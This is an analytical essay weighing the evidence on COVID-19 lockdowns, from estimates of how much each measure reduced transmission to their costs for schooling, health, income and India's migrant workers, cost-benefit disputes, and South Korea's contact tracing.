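Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary also titled *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, object that the model leaves out the automatic fall in R as the virus runs out of people to infect. This effect is real, but it can't explain much of the fall here. The model estimated that only 3.2% to 4% of people had caught the virus by 4 May, and the English antibody survey found about 5%. That much immunity would lower R by around 4 or 5%, but R actually fell by 82%. Voluntary caution is much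 more likely to be the important factor missing from the model.

### What did each measure add?

*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann et al., 2020) extended the same model to 41 countries, which had introduced their measures at different times and in different orders. For each pair of measures, one was in force without the other for an average of 504 days, added up across all the countries. That was enough to estimate the effects of most measures separately.

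| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12% to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed, such as bars and gyms | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
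| Stay-at-home order, added to all the others | 13% | −5% to 31% |
| Everything together | 77% | 67% to 85% |

The effects multiply. R averaged 3.3 in these countries before any measures. A limit of ten people, the closure of most businesses and the closure of schools and universities would bring it to

3.3 × 0.58 × 0.73 × 0.62 ≈ 0.87

and adding a stay-at-home order would bring it to about 0.75. An average country could therefore probably have made its epidemic shrink without confining anyone. Closing only the high-risk businesses, instead of most businesses, gives 0.97, which is still just below 1.

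Even a small fall in R, from 0.87 to 0.75, could prevent a lot of infections. The calculation that gave four further infections per infected person at an R of 0.8 gives between six and seven at 0.87 and three at 0.75. If the estimate of 13% is right, the order would prevent about half of the infections still to come, although it would do nothing for people already infected. If the true effect is zero, which is within the interval, it would prevent none.

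The estimate for stay-at-home orders held up well when Brauner and colleagues varied their data and assumptions, staying below 17.5% in 96% of 206 alternative analyses. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, another team fitted its own model to the same data and found generally smaller effects but a very similar ranking of the measures.

Countries that ordered people to stay at home nearly always had all the other measures in place by then, so 13% is what the order added to them. An order issued alone would presumably have done much more, since people who stay at home don't go to concerts or bars either. Fear could account for part of any of the measured effects. When a government closes every school in the country, parents may conclude that the virus is serious and stop seeing their friends. Brauner and colleagues tested for hidden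 influences of this sort and found their results fairly stable, but they say they can't rule them out.

Wibbens, Koo and McGahan (2020), in *Which COVID policies are most effective?*, were less optimistic about doing without strict measures. They found that a widely used set of policies, which included *advice* to stay at home, slowed the virus but contained it only in a few places where people complied unusually well. But those policies allowed gatherings of up to 100 people, so the result doesn't rule out that stricter limits on gatherings would have been enough.

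### Neighbouring towns with different rules

To separate the effect of a lockdown order from the effect of fear, researchers can compare people who were about equally afraid but lived under different rules. In spring 2020, the towns of Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while neighboring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile phone data to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and mid-April. When the two economists simply compared weeks and counties with and without an order, orders appeared to cut visits roughly in half. When they compared businesses in the same commuting area in the same week, the effect shrank to about 7%. They conclude that legal orders explained only 7 of the 60 percentage points. (Keown and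 Paton report this as 7% of the fall, but 7 out of 60 is about 12%.)

Other patterns in the data suggest that fear explained most of the rest. Visits fell further in counties where more people had died. Customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same line of business, which no order required. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%. An update from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute found that orders had a similar effect in a later period (8.9%) to the one they had in the spring (7.7%).

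The study measures visits to businesses rather than infections or deaths, and a dinner party at home doesn't appear in the data. It would also miss any effect an order had across the border. If the Illinois order frightened people in Iowa, the comparison would count their caution as voluntary.

The result still fits surprisingly well with the estimate from 41 countries. If everyone goes out 7% less and people meet at random, the number of meetings falls to 0.93 × 0.93, or about 86% of what it was. That would reduce R by about 14%, and Brauner and colleagues estimated 13%. The match may be luck, because shops and restaurants are only some of the places where people infect each other.

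Relying on voluntary caution in place of every order could still have led to more deaths, because people reacted strongly to local deaths, which reflect infections from about three weeks earlier. If people stay at home only once neighbours are dying, the epidemic may already have grown several times larger.

Other comparisons between places give conflicting answers. *Stay-at-home orders associate with subsequent decreases in COVID-19 cases and fatalities* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared how cases and deaths changed in American counties after an order with how they changed elsewhere over the same period, and found that orders were followed by decreases in both. This method controls for fixed differences between counties, but if local fear surges at the same time as an order, its effects can still be mistaken for those of the order.

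*The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality* (Mader and Rüttenauer, 2022) took the same approach as the "synthetic California" study, with data from 169 countries. According to Keown and Paton, it found no consistent, significant effect of any measure on deaths or infections. Some measures may still have had a moderate effect, which data this noisy could easily hide.

### Can the studies be averaged?

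A meta-analysis combines the conflicting results of many studies into an average. The best-known meta-analysis of lockdowns is by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke.

The economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke released the first version of their working paper, *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns*, in January 2022. According to the fact-checking site Science Feedback, news reports presented it as a "Johns Hopkins study", after the university where Hanke is a professor, and said it showed that lockdowns had reduced COVID-19 deaths by only 0.2%. The paper estimated that stay-at-home orders reduced deaths by 2.9% on average. It also said that studies of specific measures offered no broad evidence of a noticeable effect.

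The estimate grew in later versions. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023), in *Did lockdowns work?*, a book that revised and extended the working paper, used studies of specific measures to estimate that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States had reduced COVID-19 deaths by 10.7%. The Institute of Economic Affairs, the free-market think tank that published the book, translates this into about 23,000 deaths prevented in Europe and 16,000 in the United States. (The British inquiry also has an estimate of 23,000, but for the deaths that an earlier lockdown would have prevented in England alone.)

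The book calls this effect "negligible" and compares it with a year's flu deaths, which it puts at 72,000 in Europe and 38,000 in the United States. *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024), the version published in *Public Choice*, calls it "relatively small". Preventing 39,000 deaths is negligible only when compared with something else, such as the harm the lockdowns did or the benefits their supporters promised.

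A more basic problem is that the average combines mild and severe measures. *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns* (2023), another version of the work, defines a lockdown as at least one compulsory measure against the virus. By this definition, a country that only required masks on buses was in lockdown, and so was Sweden when it restricted gatherings. The average effect could therefore be small even if the severe measures prevented many deaths.

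The choice of studies matters just as much. That 2023 version began with 19,646 candidates and kept a small fraction. Herby and colleagues left out studies such as Flaxman's, which estimate what would have happened by running a model of the epidemic. This is reasonable, because a model that lets R fall only when governments act will show that government action works. But many of the remaining studies compare stricter places with milder ones, so they can't detect a benefit that all those places shared. Cochrane Austria, part of an international network that assesses medical evidence, noted that the 2022 review's selection criteria focused more on what to exclude than on what to include. *Comment on "A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns"*, a 2022 working paper, raised concerns about the subject of the meta-analysis and how the economists carried it out. Herby and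 colleagues replied in 2023.

Another general difficulty is that a meta-analysis usually gives more weight to studies with narrower margins of error. Suppose one study finds that lockdowns prevented 0% of deaths, give or take 1 percentage point, and another finds 30%, give or take 10. Under the standard formula, the first counts a hundred times as much as the second, and the average is 0.3%. That makes sense if both studies measure the same thing well and differ only by chance. But a margin of error describes how noisy the data are, and a study that compares the wrong places can still have a very narrow one.

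Murphy and colleagues, in the Royal Society review, counted studies instead of averaging their results. Of the 338 studies of social distancing they included, 151 dealt with stay-at-home orders, and 119 of those found a substantial benefit. Most of the studies that measured the effect on R found a reduction of around 50%, though the results ranged from 6% to 81%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, with 16 studies finding a reduction and nine finding no significant association.

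The 119 positive studies are far from independent, because most of them cover the same few months of 2020, and counting them gives a careful study no more weight than a careless one. They also define lockdown differently. One study counts a ban on all gatherings plus the closure of non-essential businesses as a lockdown, without a stay-at-home order, and finds that this cut R by 52% in Europe's first two waves. Murphy and colleagues rated most of the evidence they reviewed as low or very low in certainty, because nearly all of it was observational. They also misreport the interval that Brauner and colleagues gave for stay-at-home orders as 5% to 31% instead of −5% to 31%, which makes the data seem to rule out an effect of zero.

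The evidence on transmission is stronger than the evidence on deaths, even though fewer infections should mean fewer deaths. This is probably partly because deaths are rarer and come later, which makes effects on them harder to detect. Keown and Paton also suggest that the people in most danger had the strongest reasons to stay at home anyway, so a stay-at-home order mainly changed the behaviour of people who were less likely to die. The order could then prevent many infections but relatively few deaths, at least until the virus spread from the young to the old.

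### Why the estimates are so far apart

Suppose that 1,000 people in a town would die if everyone carried on as normal. People's own caution reduces this to 300. Closing schools and businesses and banning gatherings reduces it further to 120, and an order to stay at home then reduces it to 100. How many deaths did the lockdown prevent?

Estimates of how many deaths lockdowns prevented depend on what "lockdown" means. In an invented example, if it means everything that changed, it prevented 900 of 1,000 deaths (90%). If it means everything the government did, compared with voluntary caution alone, it prevented 200 of 300 (67%). If it means only the stay-at-home order, it prevented 20 of 120 (17%). Real studies differ in much the same way.

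| Study | What "lockdown" means | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaxman and colleagues | All measures in 11 countries | No change in R at all | 3.1 million deaths prevented, about 96% |
| Brauner and colleagues | An order to stay at home | All the other measures without the order | R 13% lower (−5% to 31%) |
| Goolsbee and Syverson | A local order to stay at home | Nearby businesses under no order | 7 of the 60 points by which visits fell |
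| Herby and colleagues, 2022 | An order to stay at home | Places without an order | 2.9% fewer deaths |
| Herby and colleagues, 2023 | At least one compulsory measure | Weaker or no compulsory measures | 10.7% fewer deaths |

Each estimate of deaths prevented also implies a number of infections prevented, which gives another way to judge it. In Flaxman's 11 countries, infecting another 1% of the population would mean about 3.75 million infections and, at a fatality rate of 1%, about 37,500 deaths. If the measures prevented 3.1 million deaths there, they kept about 80% of the population from catching the virus. If compulsory measures prevented only 23,000 deaths in Europe, compulsion kept less than 1% of the population from catching it.

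Neither seems likely. The first assumes that people would have kept meeting as usual while a large share of the elderly died around them. The second assumes that voluntary caution would have stopped the virus almost as quickly as the compulsory measures did. In New York, about a fifth of residents had caught the virus by late April 2020, even with an order in force, so another 10% of Europeans could plausibly have caught it if governments had done nothing, which would have meant about 375,000 more deaths.

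The estimate also depends on the period a study covers. Flaxman and colleagues stopped counting on 4 May 2020, which was too early to distinguish deaths the measures prevented from deaths they only delayed. Some people who survived that spring because of the measures may have caught the virus and died the following winter. Others stayed uninfected until they could be vaccinated, and may owe their lives to several rounds of restrictions.

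### Early measures and compulsory confinement

There is strong evidence that less contact between people prevented a great many deaths in early 2020. R fell from well above 2 to below 1 across Europe within weeks, while most people were still susceptible. Murphy and colleagues add that other respiratory viruses almost stopped circulating during the pandemic, and that flu came back when governments lifted restrictions. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* (Stokes, Turner and colleagues, 2022) regards it as proven that such measures reduce transmission, but says that their relative effects on deaths are not well established. Government measures and people's own caution together probably prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths in Europe that spring, and perhaps more. It is much less certain how much of this was due to governments.

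The evidence for confinement itself is weaker. The woman in Leeds had to stay at home only after her government had closed the schools and asked everyone to keep their distance, so the most relevant estimate for her is how much an order reduces R when added to other measures, which is perhaps 13% and possibly nothing. The economist Douglas Allen, who surveyed studies of lockdowns, considers a reduction in COVID-19 deaths of between 0% and 20% reasonable. Keown and Paton use that range to calculate that the first British lockdown prevented at most about 7,000 deaths. Allen's survey leaves out studies that assume lockdowns work, so its upper limit may be too low if some of those studies are partly right.

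These estimates cover only deaths from COVID-19. Keown and Paton also cite a study of 43 countries and all US states, which found that deaths from all causes rose relative to normal after governments ordered people to stay at home. The orders could have caused the increase, but governments issued them as their epidemics were getting worse, which would produce the same pattern.

Infections in England may have been falling before the order of 23 March. Keown and Paton cite the statistician Simon Wood, who used deaths to estimate earlier infections and concluded that infections had most likely begun to fall before each of England's three lockdowns. Ministers couldn't have seen this in March 2020, because the people whose deaths would reveal the peak had only just caught the virus. According to Keown and Paton, published figures on hospital deaths showed clearly by mid-April that infections had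 peaked. From then on, keeping people at home could save lives only by making infections fall faster, or by preventing a new rise if people would otherwise have gone back to meeting as before.

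## What did lockdowns cost, and who bore the cost?

Measuring the harm lockdowns caused raises the same problem as counting the deaths they prevented. Children fell behind at school, patients missed operations and restaurants lost customers, but the pandemic also left people ill, bereaved and afraid, so some of this harm would have happened without any lockdown and shouldn't be attributed to one.

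### How much did children fall behind?

School closures affected about 95% of the world's pupils. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning* (Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell, 2023) pooled 42 studies from 15 countries that compared pupils' progress before and during the pandemic. To combine results from different tests, it expressed them in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores vary. On average, pupils fell behind by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.17), enough to move a pupil ranked 50th out of 100 down to about 56th. Pupils normally gain around 0.4 standard deviations in a school year, so they lost about 35% of a year's learning.

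In most of the estimates, children from poorer families fell further behind those from richer families in both maths and reading. The median loss was 0.37 standard deviations in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and South Africa, the only middle-income countries with usable data, compared with 0.12 in rich countries. No study from a low-income country met the review's standards.

These figures measure the effect of the whole pandemic on learning. Betthäuser and colleagues planned to compare pupils whose schools closed for longer and shorter periods, but the data weren't detailed enough. Sweden kept its primary schools open, and the one Swedish study found pupils slightly ahead of where they would normally have been (+0.07). But the Danish study also found no loss (+0.02), even though Denmark closed its schools and reopened them to younger children only after about a month. A closure of a few weeks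 may therefore have done little lasting harm. Elsewhere, the losses appeared early and were larger in maths, which children learn mostly in class, so closures probably caused much of the damage.

Closing schools was a separate decision from confining people. England's schools closed to most pupils on 20 March 2020, three days before the prime minister told everyone to stay at home. Brauner and colleagues estimated that closing schools and universities reduced R much more than adding a stay-at-home order did. School closures did children the most obvious harm of any measure, but they may also have been among the most effective.

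### Have pupils caught up?

By spring 2022, when the review's data end, the average loss had neither grown nor shrunk much. The newest international results are discouraging for those who hoped pupils would recover once schools were running normally. In September 2026 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published the 2025 results of PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, average reading scores fell by about 14 points between 2022 and 2025 and maths scores by 9, while science didn't change. All three averages were the lowest so far. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* reports that reading scores have fallen 28 points since 2015, which the OECD equates to about a year and a half of learning.

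Lockdowns don't account for all of this. Reading scores had already peaked around 2012. Fortune's *School children around the world saw an ‘unprecedented drop in performance’* (2023) reported that the OECD had cautioned after the 2022 round that the link between closures and lower scores was "not so direct". The fall since 2022 is particularly hard to explain by closures, because the pupils tested in 2022 and those tested in 2025 both went through them. The first group was about 12 or 13 when schools closed, and the second was about 10. Closures could account for the difference if they harmed younger children more, but Betthäuser and colleagues found no sign that primary pupils had lost more than secondary pupils. Something else probably contributed too. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that the share of "hasty" readers, who read fast and inaccurately, nearly doubled between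 2018 and 2025.

American results are more consistent with a lasting effect of the pandemic. IBTimes UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels* (2026) describes national test data released in June 2026, in which nine-year-olds had gained four points in both maths and reading since 2022. Officials attribute this to the children having mostly started school after the closures. Thirteen-year-olds, who were learning to read and count when schools shut, have made no measurable progress since 2023 and remain well below pre-pandemic scores. If that explanation is right, many of the children who were in American schools in 2020 are still behind, even though the schools themselves have recovered.

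### Mental health and violence at home

Early surveys found that people who were isolating reported more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than people who weren't, but anxious people may have been more likely to isolate in the first place. Studies that followed the same groups from before the pandemic are more informative. A BMJ review of 134 such groups (Sun et al., 2023) found little average change in general mental health or anxiety and a small worsening in depression, with women doing somewhat worse than men. Some people, including teenagers cut off from their friends, could still have been seriously harmed. These averages also don't separate the effect of lockdown orders from the effects of fear, bereavement or job loss.

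Some of the strongest claims about mental health rest on assumptions. The cost-benefit table in Joffe's case against lockdowns uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts for less. He estimates that three months of lockdown lost about 331,000 QALYs and saved 50,000. About three-quarters of the loss is reduced wellbeing, which he calculates by assuming that lockdown caused half of the fall in people's wellbeing. If it caused a tenth, the total loss would be about 131,000 QALYs, still well above the benefit he estimates. He also expected suicides to rise by 25% over five years. They didn't rise in most of the 21 mainly rich countries that Pirkis and colleagues (2021) examined, at least in the first months of the pandemic.

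Domestic violence increased. *Sheltering in Place and Domestic Violence* (Leslie and Wilson, 2020) found that calls to the police about it in 14 American cities were 7.5% higher than expected from March to May 2020. The rise began before the stay-at-home orders, when many people were already staying in, so the orders can't have caused all of it. Police calls may also miss many cases, since it is difficult to phone for help with the abuser in the next room. England's regulations let people leave home to escape a risk of harm, but this was little help to people with nowhere to go.

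### Delayed medical care

*Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives* (Miles, Stedman and Heald, 2020) reports that the English health service provided much less ordinary care between mid-March and early June 2020. Outpatient visits fell by 64%, planned admissions by 75%, and attended appointments with family doctors by 35%. Keown and Paton cite a review which found that a month's delay in cancer treatment can raise the risk of death by around 10%, so a patient with a 20% risk would face about 22%.

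The stay-at-home order explains only part of this. It allowed people to see a doctor. The health service had also told hospitals on 17 March, six days before the lockdown, to postpone non-urgent operations and free up beds. Some patients stayed away because they feared catching the virus. Others may have taken the government's slogan, which Miles and colleagues use as their title, as a request not to bother the hospital. The order may also have protected some care, because a larger epidemic would have filled more beds with COVID-19 patients.

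Keown and Paton cite a study of England and Wales that concluded the first lockdown increased deaths overall. They rightly urge caution because there are so few studies. Some people plausibly died because they were told to stay at home, but nobody has a reliable count.

### Lost income and public debt

In spring 2020, British forecasters expected the economy to shrink by about 14% that year. The government borrowed heavily to limit the damage. According to Keown and Paton, the pandemic cost the government £376 billion, or roughly £5,600 per resident. That includes £84 billion to support businesses and £70 billion for the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of employees who had no work to do. Those two items together exceeded a year's budget for the health service.

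Public spending is a poor measure of what a lockdown cost society, though. When the government pays a furloughed waiter, taxpayers lose the money but he gains it. Society loses the meals he would have served, and the fall in national income already includes that loss. Adding furlough payments to lost output would therefore count much of the same loss twice. The borrowing matters mostly because of who will repay it, including many people who were at school in 2020.

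Much of the output would also have been lost without an order. Sweden and Denmark had similar outbreaks in March 2020, but only Denmark closed large parts of its economy. *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues, 2020) uses bank records to compare spending in the two countries. Spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and 29% in Denmark, so the closures explain about 4 percentage points of Denmark's fall, or 14% of it. That is close to the roughly 12% that Goolsbee and Syverson's figures imply for American stay-at-home orders.

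The Scandinavian comparison also gives unusually direct evidence of who bore the burden. Denmark's closures led people under 30 to cut their spending more than young Swedes did, but Danes over 70 cut theirs less than Swedes of the same age, perhaps because they felt safer going out when younger people were staying at home.

### India's migrant workers

Voluntary caution explains much less of what happened in India. The country had only about 500 confirmed cases on 24 March 2020, when the prime minister announced at 8 p.m. that everyone would have to stay at home from midnight. Millions of people who had moved to the cities for work, many of them paid by the day and living in shared rooms, lost their income overnight and couldn't get home because trains and buses had stopped.

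The Stranded Workers Action Network, a group of volunteers, spoke to about 11,000 of these workers in the first three weeks. Nearly nine in ten said their employers had not paid them since the lockdown began, and 96% had received no food rations from the government. These workers had contacted the group for help, so they were probably worse off than most. Many people set out on foot, some for villages hundreds of kilometres away. On 8 May a goods train killed sixteen men who had fallen asleep on the tracks near Aurangabad. The government later told parliament that more than 10 million migrant workers had returned to their home states, and that it had no figures on how many had died on the way.

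A few days' notice would have let many of the workers travel home by train, at the risk of spreading the virus. The government began running special trains for them anyway on 1 May. By then they had gone five weeks without wages, and because far more people in the cities were infected, they were more likely to carry the virus home than they would have been in March.

### Who paid, and who gained?

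In Britain, an employee's losses depended heavily on her job. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculated in April 2020 that low earners were about seven times as likely as high earners to work in a sector that the government had shut down, and employees under 25 were about two and a half times as likely as older ones. Furlough replaced most of these workers' wages, but not their tips or the work experience they missed. An accountant with a spare room could keep earning from home, and might even save money because there was less to spend it on.

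The cost of lockdown also depended on people's housing. About one in eight British households had no garden, and in England black people were nearly four times as likely as white people to have no outdoor space at home. Lockdowns also protected people least in crowded homes. In 2019 guidance on flu, which Keown and Paton quote, the World Health Organization had warned that confining households could increase the risk to the people in them. A bus driver who shared a flat with his parents still had to go to work, and if he caught the virus there, his parents couldn't get away from him at home.

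The health benefits went mainly to the old. Suppose that a lockdown reduced everyone's chance of catching the virus by ten percentage points. With the infection fatality rates of Levin and colleagues, the gain for two people would be roughly this:

| Age | Fall in the risk of death | Years of life left | Average gain in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.10 × 15% = 1.5% | 6 | 0.09 years, or about a month |
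| 25 | 0.10 × 0.01% = 0.001% | 57 | 0.0006 years, or about 5 hours |

For the 25-year-old, five hours is a very poor return on several weeks at home. She might also gain a living grandmother and a hospital bed if she broke her leg, which the table leaves out. Nor did all old people do well out of it. Many residents of care homes spent their last months without visitors, and some of them would have preferred to take the risk. But retired people with pensions and homes of their own generally gained the most protection and lost the least income. (Whether they owe the others something is a separate question.)

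### How a cost-benefit analysis can reach either verdict

To set the deaths prevented against these losses, economists put both in money. Suppose that a lockdown prevents 100,000 deaths, and that each person saved would otherwise have lost 10 years of life. The British health service generally pays at most about £30,000 for a treatment that gives a patient one more QALY. At that rate, ignoring any ill health in those years, the gain is

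100,000 × 10 × £30,000 = £30 billion

British transport officials, when they decide whether a safer junction is worth building, use a value of about £2 million for each death prevented. At that rate the gain is

100,000 × £2 million = £200 billion

If the lockdown cost £100 billion, it was a terrible mistake by the first calculation but an excellent bargain by the second, on the same facts.

The health service has a limited budget, so its limit of £30,000 for a year of life reflects what the same money could do for other patients. The transport figure comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks. Someone who would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying is in effect valuing her life at £2 million. But people who die on the roads are often young. Using £2 million for somebody with 10 years left values each year at £200,000, nearly seven times what the health service would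 pay. A lockdown isn't paid for out of the health budget, though, so there is no strong reason to apply the health service's limit to it.

The value of preventing a death also depends on how many years the person had left. *Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* (2020), an analysis from the London School of Economics, assumed eight years and put a value of £100 billion on the deaths that Britain's switch to suppression would prevent. It did not calculate the costs, which it said would include loneliness, domestic violence, unemployment and harm to children's development.

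In *Is the lockdown worth it?*, Jessop doubts that a method designed for new medicines and railways suits a national emergency at all. He points out that nobody weighed up the Second World War this way, and he thinks people may reasonably pay much more to spare others a "ghastly end in a converted conference centre". That is a fair reason to put a higher value on preventing a death, but a government still has to say what it would pay to prevent one before it can say when a lockdown has become too expensive.

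Some studies report the cost of each death prevented instead of choosing a value for a life. *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality* estimates that two lockdowns in Israel cost between $3.1 million and $10.6 million per death prevented, while the first vaccination campaign cost about $61,000. Those lockdowns would fail a cost-benefit test even if each death prevented were valued at £2 million. No vaccines were available in spring 2020, so the comparison with vaccination doesn't count against the first lockdown.

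### Two analyses with opposite conclusions

Miles and colleagues concluded that Britain's first lockdown cost more than it gained on every assumption they thought reasonable. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, a study of American restrictions between March and August 2020, found a net benefit of $301 billion to $551 billion. The results differ even though the American study did not put a much higher value on life.

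| | Miles and colleagues (UK) | *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 20,000 to about 450,000 | 940,000 to 1.04 million |
| Share of the population | 0.03% to 0.7% | about 0.3% |
| Value of preventing one death | £150,000 or £300,000, plus £20,000 in saved treatment | $338,000 (about £260,000) |
| Cost of the restrictions | at least £200 billion, or 9% of a year's GDP | at most a little over $320 billion, or about 1.5% of GDP |
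| Result | Lowest cost is 40% above the highest benefit | Net benefit |

The British and American studies differ mainly in their estimates of what the restrictions cost. Miles and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the expected fall in British GDP to the lockdown. Their lowest estimate of its cost is £200 billion, or about 9% of GDP. If preventing a death is worth £320,000, the lockdown would have had to prevent 625,000 deaths to justify that cost, more than the 510,000 in Imperial College's worst case. If restrictions had cost Britain only 1.5% of GDP, or about £33 billion, preventing a little over 100,000 deaths would have been enough. If American restrictions had cost 9% of GDP, they would have cost about $1.9 trillion, far more than the benefits estimated in the American study.

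In an article for Imperial College London, Miles defends his figure as a low one because it leaves out lost output after 2020, missed medical care and the damage to education. These are real omissions, but two-thirds is still a very large share to attribute to the lockdown when the Scandinavian and American comparisons suggest something nearer an eighth.

The American study, by contrast, may overstate the benefits of the restrictions. It estimates that they prevented at least 101 million symptomatic infections, equal to nearly a third of the population, which is plausible only if people would otherwise have taken few precautions. If voluntary caution caused most of the lost income, it should also have prevented many of the deaths that the restrictions are credited with preventing.

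Costs and benefits should be measured against the same counterfactual. As a rough estimate, if the whole fall in GDP was worth £300 billion and the British stay-at-home order caused 12% of it, the order cost about £36 billion. Keown and Paton say that about 30,000 people died of COVID-19 during the first lockdown. If the order halved the infections still to come, which is roughly what a 13% cut in R implies, it prevented about 30,000 more deaths. That benefit exceeds the cost if each death prevented is valued at £2 million (£60 billion in total), but not if each is valued at £320,000 (less than £10 billion). If the order prevented only 7,000 deaths, the most that Keown and Paton think likely, the cost exceeds the benefit at either value. This estimate leaves out children's schooling, loneliness and the value of being free to leave the house.

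These figures are too uncertain to settle whether the order was worth it, but they put its costs and benefits much closer together than either published study does. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, a review of such studies, notes that they disagree about whether lockdowns did more good than harm, even though some on each side reach the same conclusion across a range of inputs. Varying the inputs does little to correct a study that compares the lockdown with the wrong alternative.

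### Did the lockdowns fail accepted ethical tests?

Keown, a professor of ethics, and Paton, an economist, think the English lockdowns failed to meet a set of conditions that specialists in public health ethics had already accepted. The five conditions come from a 2002 article by the bioethicist James Childress and colleagues. Four closely resemble the proportionality test: a measure must probably work, do more good than harm, be necessary and infringe people's freedom as little as possible. The fifth requires the government to explain and justify the measure to the public.

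Keown and Paton say the government met none of these, except that it did consider, inadequately, how many lives it might save. They argue that most of the fall in contact was voluntary, so compulsion added little. They also say that all four of the main cost-benefit studies, including the one by Miles and colleagues, found costs far above any possible benefit. The government doesn't appear to have done its own study before acting. Keown and Paton accept that a temporary lockdown could be justified in an extreme case, but regard the policy as close to a "tunnel-visioned focus on prolonging life at all costs".

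A defender of the first lockdown can answer that Childress and colleagues require a measure to be *probably* effective, given what people know at the time, and Keown and Paton concede that nobody could have known in March 2020 that infections might already be falling. Keown and Paton's argument about costs also conflicts with their argument about necessity. They cite Goolsbee and Syverson to show that orders changed behaviour very little, and Miles and colleagues to show that the lockdown cost about £200 billion. But if people would have stayed away from shops and restaurants anyway, the lockdown can't be responsible for two-thirds of what those businesses lost.

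This reply doesn't answer the charge that the lockdown was unnecessary. An order that changes little still makes it a crime to visit a friend, so it needs a reason even if it does little harm. The best reason is that voluntary caution might have come too late or faded too soon, which ministers had some grounds to fear in March. They had less excuse in later lockdowns, when they could have looked at what people had done the first time.

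Keown and Paton are most convincing on the fifth condition, public justification. Rishi Sunak, who was chancellor in 2020, said in an August 2022 interview that he hadn't been allowed to discuss the trade-offs in cabinet, and that the official line was not to acknowledge that there were any. He was then campaigning to become prime minister and had reasons to distance himself from the policy. But in a six-page ethical framework for a flu pandemic, published in 2007, the government had told ministers to be open about their decisions and give reasons for them. A minister who followed it in 2020 would have had to tell the woman in Leeds what the government expected her confinement to achieve, and what it expected other people to lose.

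## Could narrower or shorter restrictions have done the same work?

The rule of least restrictive means forbids a lockdown if something milder would achieve the same aim. In March 2020 ministers had to guess whether anything milder would. Some countries have since shown how much they could achieve by tracing infected people or relying mostly on voluntary caution, and inquiries in Britain and New Zealand have examined whether lockdowns there could have been shorter. Even if hindsight shows that a milder measure would have worked, the government may not have been able to know that at the time or had the means to carry it out.

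### Finding the infected

South Korea never ordered its whole population to stay at home, although it had a large outbreak before most of Europe did. A cluster at a church in Daegu pushed new cases to about 900 a day at the end of February 2020, but by the middle of March they had fallen to roughly 100 a day. By the end of the year, COVID-19 had killed about 900 of South Korea's 52 million people and more than 70,000 of Britain's 67 million.

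The South Koreans had prepared for this after a 2015 MERS outbreak that infected 186 people and killed 38. Parliament let health officials trace patients through phone locations, card payments and security cameras, and regulators gained a fast way to approve tests in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases, officials asked companies to develop a test. They approved the first one eight days later. People who had been in contact with an infected person had to stay home for two weeks, and local officials brought them food and checked on them.

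South Korea still imposed some blanket restrictions, closing schools, shortening restaurants' opening hours and, in the winter of 2020–21, banning private gatherings of five or more. Tracing also intruded on people's privacy. After an outbreak in Seoul's nightclubs in May 2020, officials used phone records to find people who had been nearby. Newspapers had reported that some of the clubs were popular with gay men, and many visitors were afraid of being outed, so the city offered anonymous tests. The woman in Leeds might well rather let an official read her card statements than spend a spring indoors, but not everyone would.

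Tracing also stops being narrow when there are too many cases. According to the minutes of a SAGE meeting on 18 February 2020, English health officials could cope with five new cases a week, which meant isolating 800 contacts. They hoped to reach 50 cases and 8,000 contacts. That is 160 contacts for each case. The COVID-19 Independent Continuous Review, Improvement and Advice Group's *Review of the Auckland February 2021 COVID-19 Outbreak* (2023) gives a similar ratio for New Zealand, with 2,150 close contacts for 15 cases. At 150 contacts per case and two weeks of quarantine, 1,000 new cases a day would put

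1,000 × 150 × 14 = 2.1 million

people in quarantine at once, ignoring any overlap. Nearly all of them would be uninfected. And New Zealand, which could trace contacts as well as almost anyone, still locked Auckland down twice during that outbreak, for three days and then for seven, so that its tracers could catch up.

Britain gave up tracing in the community on 12 March 2020. It later budgeted £22 billion for the first year of a new system, but in March 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence that the system had been effective. By then England had gone into two more national lockdowns. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had not yet published its separate report on testing and tracing when it released its findings on the lockdowns. Tracing may have fallen short partly because it works only if people isolate, and many couldn't afford to. In surveys by Smith and colleagues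 (2021), only about 43% of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated. South Korea's method was therefore an alternative for a country that had started in January, or in 2015, but not for Britain in the week of 23 March.

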